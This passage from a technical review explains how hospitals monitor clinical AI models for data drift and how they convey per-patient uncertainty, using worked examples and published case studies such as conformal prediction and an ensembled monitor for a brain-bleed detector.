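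Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that these cut-offs ignore error rates. They show that when nothing has changed, the rescaled index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, which lets users calculate how much of it is noise. With ten bins and a very large reference group, chance alone produces an average index of 9 divided by the number of recent patients. A clinic with 100 recent patients would average 0.09 and exceed 0.1 about a third of the time, even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 patients the average is about 0.001, so a cut-off of 0.1 misses many changes too large to be due to chance.

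Still, there is a good reason not to replace the index with a significance test. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* points out that in very large samples, ordinary tests detect differences too small to matter clinically. The index measures the size of a change, while a test measures the evidence for one, so it seems sensible to require both before sending an alert.

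The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two samples. This can easily happen in a hospital, for instance when a new diagnosis code comes into use, so analysts usually merge rare categories or add a small constant to each bin.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, calculated the index every quarter for a model that predicts from triage information whether an emergency patient in Western Australia will be admitted. They trained the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The index for the presenting complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. The index for the time since the patient's last emergency visit was moderate at first and mostly above 0.25 after 2020. The index for age stayed under 0.02, although patients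 became 1.7 years older on average.

The model did get worse. Its calibration error roughly quadrupled, from 0.012 to 0.047, although its ranking of patients did not decline (the AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards). The forecast of beds needed, which adds up the patients' probabilities, was almost exact in the training data but was later off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months reduced that error to 4.0. The index therefore correctly showed that something had changed, but it was a poor guide to when to act, because it was over the limit almost from the start, while most of the gap between the old model and the retrained ones opened after the third quarter of 2020.

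An index calculated across all patients can also miss a problem in one group. In George and colleagues' deployment, the index was acceptable in most weeks, but the AUROC among Hispanic patients was 0.71, compared with 0.81 in testing.

### Comparing whole patients

Checking one input at a time misses changes in how inputs combine. If high blood pressure becomes rarer among old patients and commoner among young ones, the distributions of age and of blood pressure can both stay exactly the same. Maximum mean discrepancy is a distance that can detect this. It starts from a similarity function k, called a kernel, which is near 1 for two nearly identical patients and near 0 for two very different ones. The squared distance is

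MMD² = (average k between two reference patients) + (average k between two recent patients) − 2 × (average k between a reference patient and a recent one)

If the two groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the distributions differ, patients resemble members of their own group more than members of the other, and the result is positive.

The three-bin example works here too, with a crude kernel that equals 1 if two patients are in the same bin and 0 if not. Two reference patients share a bin with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The probability is 0.34 for two recent patients and 0.35 for one of each. The squared distance is 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. In practice, analysts use a kernel that falls smoothly as patients become less alike, so they don't need bins.

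A distance of 0.02 means little without a threshold. To set one, the software pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test signals a shift at the 5% level. The method assumes that patients are interchangeable when nothing has changed, which is doubtful if the same patient contributes a record every day of a long stay.

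Another way to compare whole patients is to train a second model to tell reference cases from recent ones. If it does better than guessing on cases it wasn't trained on, the groups differ. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran an early large test of this idea in medical imaging, reported in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from Californian clinics and a network they had trained to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The network's sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer varied from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, so its results at a clinic with a different mix of patients could be quite different from those in the validation study.

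Koch and colleagues then simulated shifts by restricting the recent images to one kind, such as those of only adequate quality. Each of these images would have looked normal in the original data, so a check for unusual individual images would have missed the change. With 1,000 training images, the classifier detected the quality shift 81% of the time from 100 recent images and every time from 500. Maximum mean discrepancy with a learned kernel detected it 42% of the time from 500 images. That method used lower-resolution images to save memory, but the classifier still reached 98% at the same resolution. A shift to female patients only, which human experts can't see in a retina, was much harder to detect. Only the classifier detected it, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time.

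A detected shift can improve a model's performance on one measure and worsen it on another. The network's sensitivity was higher among people who also had another eye disease than among those who did not (82% against 58%), but its overall accuracy was lower (90% against 94%). A clinic that began seeing more patients with another eye disease would get an alert, and whether the change was bad would depend on which measure mattered more to the clinic. Koch and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation that a shift need not lead to poor performance, and they propose using the tests to trigger an investigation by the manufacturer.

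### Testing the model's outputs

A model's inputs can change in many ways that don't affect its predictions. An analyst can ignore those changes by comparing only the model's outputs. This is called black box shift detection because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a hospital can use it on a vendor's product. One way to compare the outputs is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible score, it calculates the share of patients in each group at or below that score, then finds the largest gap between the groups. In the three-bin example, the cumulative shares are 50%, 80% and 100% in the reference group and 40%, 70% and 100% in the recent one, so the largest gap is ten points. With 500 patients in each group, a gap above about nine points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

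In Koch and colleagues' study, tests of this kind detected the shift towards patients with other eye diseases every time from 100 recent images. They detected most other shifts less reliably than the classifier did, but they needed no training data from the new setting.

If only the prevalence of the disease has changed, the outputs can even reveal the new prevalence. The complication model worked through earlier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so the share of patients it flags is

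share flagged = 0.80 × prevalence + 0.10 × (1 − prevalence)

When the share fell from 17% to 13.5%, the hospital could have solved this equation for the prevalence: (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. It would then have known, without any labels, that only about 30% of its alerts were now right.

The calculation holds only if the model flags the same share of patients with the disease as before, and the same share of those without it. If the prevalence had stayed at 10% while the sensitivity fell from 80% to 45%, the model would also have flagged 13.5% of patients. The number of alerts therefore can't show whether the disease has become rarer or the model is missing more than half of the cases. Distinguishing the two requires labels or some knowledge of what happened in the hospital that month.

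Pure concept drift is even harder to detect. As heart surgery improved, EuroSCORE would have kept giving the same patients the same risk estimates, and no test on unlabelled data could have detected that those estimates had become too high.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Some methods go beyond detecting a change and estimate the model's current accuracy. They rely on calibrated probabilities to work out the chance that each decision is right. A flag on a patient at 80% risk has an 80% chance of being right, and a decision not to flag a patient at 5% risk has a 95% chance. Averaging these chances over all recent patients gives the expected accuracy.

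A hypothetical model flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 50%. Of 100 patients, it gives 10 a risk of 80%, 20 a risk of 30% and 70 a risk of 5%. It should classify 8 + 14 + 66.5 = 88.5 of them correctly, an expected accuracy of 88.5%. A few months later, the three groups contain 20, 40 and 40 patients, and the expected accuracy is 16 + 28 + 38, or 82%. The hospital learns that day, without waiting for outcomes, that the model is probably making more mistakes because more of its patients are hard to classify. Adding up the probabilities separately for flagged and unflagged patients also gives the expected sensitivity and positive predictive value.

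All of this assumes that the model is calibrated for the new patients, which good calibration in testing does not guarantee. Patients to whom the model assigns a 30% risk may be an even mixture of people whose true risk is 10% and people whose true risk is 50%. The 30% is right on average, but it becomes too low if the higher-risk patients become more common. The estimate is reliable only if the predictions were right for each kind of patient and the link between inputs and outcome has not changed.

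If a new treatment then halves everyone's true risk, the model's outputs stay the same and so does the estimate. The estimated accuracy is still 82%, which happens to be close to the true 81%, but the estimate also implies that 80% of flags are right when only 40% are. In the Veterans Affairs kidney models, calibration declined while the ranking of patients held steady, so the method is likely to fail under the kind of drift most common in risk models.

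One variant uses labelled test data to set a confidence threshold. The analyst chooses the threshold so that the share of test patients above it equals the model's accuracy on those patients. The share of new patients above the same threshold is then her estimate of the model's current accuracy. This corrects for a model that was overconfident from the start, but it assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness hasn't changed. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends combining proxy measures like this with periodic revalidation on newly collected patients. That seems the right way to use them, with a small labelled sample to check whether the assumption still holds.

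### Seven hospitals in Toronto

The most thorough hospital study of label-free monitoring is *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025). It covers 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict whether each patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers trained it on admissions up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

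To choose a detector, they first compared several representations and tests on data with artificial noise or swapped inputs. The best combination used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the outputs of a network trained on the reference patients. They then applied it to real differences between patients and hospitals, and to changes over time. For changes over time, they also used a 14-day window, slightly longer than the average stay, that moved forward one day at a time.

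The detector found shifts for patients under 65, for patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, and at one hospital where the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests had changed. It found no shift between the sexes or when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. A detector that compares model outputs would not respond to a new test if the model gave that test little weight.

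The length of the time window can affect whether a shift is detected. The researchers found no shift when they compared all pandemic patients together with earlier ones, but they detected one using the 14-day window in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Once they had the outcomes, Subasri and colleagues checked whether the detected shifts had harmed model performance. Discrimination often fell, but the change varied between patient groups. With the BNP and D-dimer changes, the AUROC dropped by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and with the BNP change it dropped by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. When they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger ones. Some of these groups may have been small, so the largest drops deserve some caution.

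They also used the detector to decide when to retrain. Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and it worked best with the previous 60 days of data. With longer periods, the network overfitted or lost what it had learned before. The reported gain in AUROC over a locked model during the pandemic is 0.44, which is hard to believe. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than chance. Yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnostic groups for which the article gives figures, and other changes to the training, such as using data from all seven hospitals, gained only 0.04 or 0.05. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The study is decent evidence that retraining helped, but not of how much performance it recovered.

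Retraining also needed outcomes, and the researchers allowed for delays in collecting them when they chose the 60-day period. Label-free monitoring can prompt a hospital to start gathering outcome labels sooner, but the hospital still needs those labels to retrain the model.

### A new blood-test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, used a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model used 48 inputs to predict admission to hospital within a year. Clalit monitored the distribution of each input, and in mid-2023 its system detected a shift in one of them, the patient's most recent lactate dehydrogenase level. Levels of this enzyme rise when tissue is damaged. Investigators traced the shift to a switch to a new testing kit in March 2023. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *A global log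 for medical AI* to support MedLog, a protocol for recording every use of a medical model.

Because the model used each patient's latest result, the shift grew gradually as patients came back for new tests. To measure its effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. These changes are small, but Noori and colleagues warn that such errors could become clinically meaningful and that a more influential input could have done more damage. They do not report that any patient received worse care or that the model became less accurate.

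The case is still a good argument for watching inputs. A patient scored in March 2023 would not have had a complete one-year outcome until March 2024, and an effect this small might never have shown up in outcomes. The alert came within months, and because it concerned one named input, it led investigators to a cause they could correct. The Toronto detector might not have gone off, and if it had, its alert would have shown only that the model's outputs had changed.

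### Tools built on language models

A growing number of hospital tools produce text. A consultation note has no single correct version, so there may be no label to wait for. The supplier of the underlying language model can also replace it, as GPT-4's changed answers suggested. So instead of waiting for labels, hospitals and vendors grade samples of the tool's output, collect clinicians' feedback and repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the model changes.

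*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes all three for Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and turns it into structured entries in the patient's health record. The study's corresponding author works for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring guides for 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. For each case, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, and each picked the best and worst of three to five outputs and listed what a good output should contain. The team accepted a guide only if it scored the best output above the worst.

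They then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on every case, with ten notes per case. The first four versions, which reflected months of engineering on instructions and data formats, had median scores between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer language models from the suppliers, and its median was 95%. The 25th percentile rose even more, from between 50% and 58% to about 80%. Another supplier update could just as well make the notes worse, and a vendor that did not repeat the tests would have no early way of knowing.

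Repeating these evaluations is fairly cheap, at about $3,600 in computing for each version. The expensive part was the clinicians' 919 hours. A language model can write a scoring guide for about two cents, compared with about $29.50 for a clinician, but then one language model writes the standard for judging another. A similar problem arises if a hosted language model does the scoring, because the supplier could change that model too.

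Because the fixed cases use the same consultations every time, any lasting change in scores must come from the tool or the scorer. They cannot show how the tool performs on new kinds of patients, so the team relied on feedback from live use for that. Clinicians sent 107 comments over three months. One clinician reported that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. In response, the engineers changed the instructions and switched to a speech-recognition supplier that was better at telling speakers apart. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

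Those percentages reflect what people chose to write, so they don't measure how often the tool was wrong. A clinician who has grown used to a fault, or has stopped reading the notes carefully, reports nothing. Grading a random sample of live notes would avoid this, but finding rare errors requires a large sample. If one note in a hundred contains a serious mistake, a reviewer who reads 100 has a 37% chance of finding none.

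Software can detect some faults without anyone reading the notes. In Hyperscribe's tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, typically because the language model returned text in the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these, so 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. A rise in the error rate would immediately show that something had changed. But this check would miss a well-formatted note that attributes a father's illness to the patient.

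## The case for showing how sure the model is about each patient

Monitoring shows a hospital how a model performs across hundreds or thousands of patients, but a radiologist reading one scan needs to know whether to believe the model's prediction for that patient. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital team that used more than ten years of CT scans to build a model that sorts tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, by risk. These tumours are rare, so the team could not get more data, and the radiologists asked how sure they could be about a prediction for a new patient.

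Overall test figures don't show how sure a model is about each patient. In ADNEX's external test, 72% of its flags were right, but that average covers women with plainly malignant tumours and women with borderline ones. An uncertainty display should show the surgeon which kind of patient she has.

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that a medical model should be able to return "I don't know" when it is very uncertain about a patient, just as doctors often ask a colleague about an unusual case. Someone can then look again or order another test. They point out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to give that answer.

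*Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case. Patients ask their doctors "Are you sure?", and a doctor using a model built only for average accuracy has no consistent way to answer. Women with a heart attack, for instance, have different symptoms from men, so a model can be accurate overall but unreliable for many women. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for groups as well as individuals.

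Some patients want to know how uncertain their risk estimates are. For *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues spoke to patient groups, including one for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. One member recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable it was. Knowing the range around it might have led to a different treatment.

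### Noisy cases and unfamiliar cases

A prediction of 50% can mean two different things. The model may have been trained on thousands of similar patients, half of whom had the disease, with nothing in the data to separate the sick from the healthy. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy measurements and chance differences between people. Or the model may have been trained on hardly any similar patients, so its 50% is little more than a guess. This is epistemic uncertainty, and Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs on MRI scans and is then used on a patient whose organs are mirrored.

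Training several models can help to tell the two apart. Suppose five models, each trained on a different sample of patients, all give one patient a risk of 50%. They give a second patient 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average is 50% both times, but only the second patient's result depends on which sample the developers happened to use. If p_i is the risk from model i and p̄ is the average, the uncertainty about the outcome splits into two parts:

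p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

For the first patient, the uncertainty is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, all of it noise. For the second, it is 0.25 = 0.133 + 0.117, so nearly half comes from disagreement between the models.

A doctor should respond differently to uncertainty from a noisy case than to uncertainty from a case unfamiliar to the model. She has to accept the risk of a noisy case and plan for it, but for an unfamiliar one she can collect more data, ask an expert or disregard the model. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* objects that most clinical systems combine both kinds of uncertainty in one confidence score. Heatmaps that mark uncertain regions of a scan often reflect gaps in the training data, and a doctor may mistake that uncertainty for ambiguity in the patient.

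Banerji and colleagues call the division between uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from lack of knowledge somewhat artificial, since a new data source such as a wearable device can add both knowledge and noise. Noise is also irreducible only for a given set of measurements, and a sharper scan may remove some of it.

The effective sample size is a simpler sign that a patient is unfamiliar to the model. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* describes it as the number of similar patients that the development data effectively contained, with similarity defined by the model. A doctor doesn't need statistical training to be wary of a prediction based on the equivalent of 12 patients.

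### Correcting the stated probability

The simplest display is the model's own probability, which is useful only if it is calibrated. Scores as overconfident as those of the vehicle-and-animal classifier would badly mislead a doctor.

To correct the scores, an analyst takes labelled patients left out of training and fits the same logistic regression that measures the calibration intercept and slope. She then passes every new prediction through the fitted equation. If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5, the log-odds of a 95% prediction fall from 2.94 to 1.47, which gives a corrected prediction of 81%. For neural networks that choose among several diagnoses, the usual version is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities.

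Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the share of patients at about that score who had the disease, but never gives a higher score a lower probability. This can correct errors that a straight line can't, but it needs more patients. None of these methods helps a binary model that ranks patients badly, because they don't improve the ranking.

The same labelled patients can also show how precise the correction is. Riley and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether breast cancer will recur within five years. Among women whose predicted risk was 80%, the actual risk was between 78% and 100%, with 95% confidence. Among those with a predicted risk of 20%, it was between about 25% and 45%, so the model had probably underestimated their risk. But every woman with the same predicted risk gets the same range, whether she resembles thousands of others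 in the data or has a very unusual history.

### Refitting the model on different patients

Bootstrapping can give each patient's prediction its own uncertainty interval. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the development data, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then rebuilds the model from scratch and records its prediction for the patient. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of these predictions form the interval.

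Kompa and colleagues used 1,000 models of heart disease to estimate how uncertain the prediction was for each patient. Two patients had fairly similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the models was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. The researchers would want more information about the patient with the larger spread before making a decision.

How certain a model can be about a patient's risk depends heavily on how many patients it was developed from. Riley and colleagues built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 40,830 patients, then built another from a random 500 of them. The small model gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%. A doctor could hardly base a decision on a range that wide, but the 24% alone would have looked usable. Few clinical tools show such an interval, but CRASH, which predicts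 the outcome of a traumatic brain injury, does. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%, so the risk is high even at the lower end.

Refitting a large neural network a thousand times takes too much computation, so developers usually train an ensemble, a handful of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random points. They average the predictions and treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation because it uses one network, switching off random parts of it each time it processes the scan. Kompa and colleagues report that both methods give good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. But in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) cite comparisons in which such methods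 did not consistently beat the confidence score of a single network.

Bayesian models directly produce a range of predictions for each patient because they start with a distribution of plausible parameters instead of a single best set. Riley and colleagues cite one that predicted which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its developers could pick out patients whose intervals crossed the 20% decision threshold, and found that predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

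Some statisticians raise a serious objection to showing intervals. If a patient has a 30% risk of dying within five years, nobody knows whether he will be among the 30 in 100 who die, and they think a range around the 30% only complicates the conversation. Decision theory partly supports them, because the expected benefit of a treatment usually changes in a straight line with the risk. A doctor who must choose now therefore needs only the average of the plausible risks, however wide their range.

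Riley and colleagues have two answers. The first is that accounting for uncertainty can change the average risk itself. In their example, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average of his plausible risks is 4.7%, which changes the decision. This seems a minor point, since it affects only people very close to the threshold. The second, stronger answer is that the doctor can often order another test before deciding. For a man with a 0.5% risk and an interval from 0.1% to 10%, that may be worth doing if he is 40 and healthy, but not if he is 85 with several other illnesses.

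All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of patients in the development data. They don't account for faulty labels or a new scanner, and if the model is miscalibrated, the interval surrounds the wrong number.

### Conformal prediction with 99 scans

Banerji and colleagues favour conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a shortlist. If a patient had a headache, the doctor would see every diagnosis that remains plausible, not just "migraine". The split version works with any trained model. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it in three steps.

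First, the hospital collects calibration cases, for example 99 brain scans with confirmed diagnoses that the developers did not use for training. Each scan's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis, so a probability of 90% gives a score of 0.10 and a probability of only 20% gives a score of 0.80.

Second, the analyst sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the cut-off. For n cases and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up if necessary. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85.

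Third, for each new scan, the software calculates the score each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one. It keeps the diagnoses with scores at or below the cut-off, which here are those with a probability of at least 15%.

| Possible diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 55% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Calcification | 30% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Tumour | 10% | 0.90 | No |
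| Normal | 5% | 0.95 | No |

The radiologist sees "bleed or calcification". If the model had given a bleed 96%, she would see only "bleed", and if the probabilities were nearly equal, she would see all four options. When the list of possible diagnoses is long, none may reach 15%. The set is then empty, which Kompa and colleagues regard as one way for a model to decline to answer.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score for the new scan's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is in the set. Ties can only raise that chance. This holds even for a poor model, but the sets are longer because the model gives low probabilities to true diagnoses, which raises the cut-off.

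### Why the 90% is an average

The 90% is an average over all patients, so Banerji and colleagues claim too much when they describe the result as a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual. Kompa and colleagues, who also recommend the method, say that a guarantee for each specific patient is impossible in general. They say the difference is like the one between the average survival rate for a cancer and a survival rate predicted from one patient's details.

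The shortfall can be concentrated in a particular group. Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical skin clinic in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients, the clinic still meets its 90% target. They found a similar imbalance between diagnoses in a real dataset of skin lesions with seven possible conditions. The sets met the overall target, but they contained the true diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

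The shortfall can also fall on the difficult scans. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) used 17,778 CT images of organs to test a popular variant designed to keep the sets small. Only 10 images got a set with more than one answer, and six of those sets contained the true answer. Ten images are weak evidence about coverage, but it is more worrying that the method marked almost no image as uncertain.

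One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group or diagnosis. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which this kept the coverage rate steady across demographic groups. But each group needs its own labelled cases, which are hard to find for a rare disease. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that many labelled cases might do better to use them to improve the model.

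The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples, and a hospital normally has just one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on microscope images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%. When they calibrated with 10 images, 19% of the calibration samples gave a true coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared. For the 99 scans in the example above, their formula gives about a 6% chance of coverage below 85%. That seems tolerable, but a hospital that relied on the guarantee and calibrated with 10 cases could use a bad cut-off for years.

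The method is less useful for yes-or-no questions. The possible answers are "disease", "no disease" and "either", and a doctor learns nothing from "either". Mehrtens and colleagues show that a model can reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single answer for 80% of patients, a wrong one for 10% and "either" for 10%. It can also reach it by giving "either" for 90% and a wrong single answer for 10%. Both results satisfy the guarantee, and the guarantee no longer holds if new patients stop resembling the calibration cases.

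### Models that decline to answer

A model can also withhold an uncertain prediction. Kompa and colleagues describe a rule based on penalties. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and c, between 0 and 1, for declining to answer. If the most likely diagnosis has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers when p is at least 80%. Alternatively, an analyst can choose a target accuracy and use labelled cases to find the confidence level above which the model reliably achieves it. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this approach to hospitals that want accurate single answers, because conformal prediction does not control how often its one-item sets are right.

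*Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* describes an early clinical example, in which software divided a night's sleep into stages and highlighted the uncertain segments for an expert to review. COMPOSER, a sepsis model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues published in 2021, applied the idea to alerts. It uses conformal prediction to compare each patient with earlier patients who had sepsis and earlier patients who did not. If the patient resembles neither group, perhaps because of missing or erroneous data, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. In testing, this happened for about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The drawback is that a septic patient whose result is indeterminate gets no warning from the model at that time.

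In 2024, Boussina and colleagues compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments in San Diego started using COMPOSER. The in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards. The study had no randomised control group and did not test the model without its "indeterminate" option, so it can't show how much that option contributed.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in 2023, decides whether to rely on the model or the clinician for each patient. It uses past cases with known diagnoses to find the range of model scores in which clinicians were right more often than the model, and defers to the clinician when a patient's score falls in that range. In a simulation on past British breast-screening cases, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers. The clinicians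 in those cases had given their opinions without knowing that a system would use their opinions only for some patients.

### Five submodels checking a brain-bleed detector

Most of these methods need the model's internal scores or its training data, but a hospital that buys a commercial product may get only a yes or no. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a check for this situation, the ensembled monitoring model. They trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 public CT studies to find bleeding in the brain. Each network reads the same scan as the commercial detector and gives its own yes or no. The share of the five that agree with the detector, from 0% to 100%, indicates how much to trust its answer. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that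 the radiologist sees this as green, yellow or red.

The researchers tested the system on 2,919 studies from Stanford, their own institution, using a closed, FDA-cleared detector. Of those studies, 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

When all five submodels agreed, the detector was wrong 9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, it was wrong 35% of the time, so their agreement is clearly informative. But the submodels unanimously supported 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or 23%. Fang and colleagues report these errors as 4% of all scans, but the 23% figure is more relevant to a radiologist who wants to know how many errors the system would miss. By the study's breakdown, 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the detector had missed, and the radiologist would have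 seen green on every one. Most of the 138 errors involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resemble bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that such unanimous mistakes could give clinicians false confidence.

A scan was marked red if the detector reported a bleed and no more than two of the five submodels agreed, or if it reported no bleed and all five disagreed. Fang and colleagues calculated the gain in accuracy at three prevalences, assuming that a radiologist would correct every error among the red scans. They compared this gain with the rate of false alarms, meaning red scans on which the detector had been right.

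The two percentages are hard to compare because the gain is relative to the detector's original accuracy for that answer, while the false alarms appear to be a share of all scans. The last two columns below show both as approximate numbers per 1,000 scans, using the detector's sensitivity of about 60% and specificity of about 96%, calculated from the study's counts.

| Detector's answer | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
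|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 4–5 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1–2 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

The 38% figure looks large because the detector does so badly at that prevalence. When 5% of patients have a bleed, only about 46% of the bleeds it reports are real, and correcting the red scans raises this to about 63%. Across all three prevalences, the red signal flags roughly a third of the falsely reported bleeds but only a fifth of the missed ones.

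Fang and colleagues conclude that the signal is worth having for reported bleeds at every prevalence, but for negative results only at a prevalence of 30%. The conclusion about negative results is debatable, because a comparison based on accuracy gives missed bleeds and unnecessary second looks the same weight. At a prevalence of 5%, the radiologist would recheck 14 scans unnecessarily to find four missed bleeds. Many would accept that, since a second look takes minutes and a missed bleed can be fatal. But radiologists read these scans anyway and would find some of the missed bleeds without help, so the real benefit could be smaller than the table's figures. The researchers also seem to have chosen the cut-offs for red using the same scans on which they measured the gains, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

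The study matches its three prevalences to emergency, inpatient and outpatient care, in that order. The order is different in its own hospital figures, where prevalence is 35% for inpatients, 9% for outpatients and 7% for emergency patients. A hospital should therefore use its own prevalence and ignore the study's labels for care settings.

More training data helped up to a point, and four or five submodels worked better than one. But when 5% of patients had a bleed, large networks trained on all the data did worse than small ones trained on 918 studies. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks were fitted too closely to the training data, in which 41% of patients had a bleed.

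*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief by the same team, adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, but gives no figures. It suggests that some groups were underrepresented in the training data, or that the training and test patients were different. A finding from the original study may help explain the differences. On scans without a bleed, age and brain volume were among the strongest predictors of whether the submodels agreed with the detector. An older patient's scan might therefore get a different colour for reasons unrelated to bleeding.

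### What the clinician sees

The same uncertainty can reach the clinician in several forms, and each leaves something out.

| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 24% risk of death within 30 days | Whether the model has learned from similar patients |
| Interval | 24%, with a range of 8% to 58% | Errors from drift or poor calibration |
| Category | Red: decreased confidence | How close the case was to yellow |
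| Answer set | Bleed or calcification | Which of the two is more likely |
| Warning flag | Unfamiliar patient, no prediction | What the model would have predicted |

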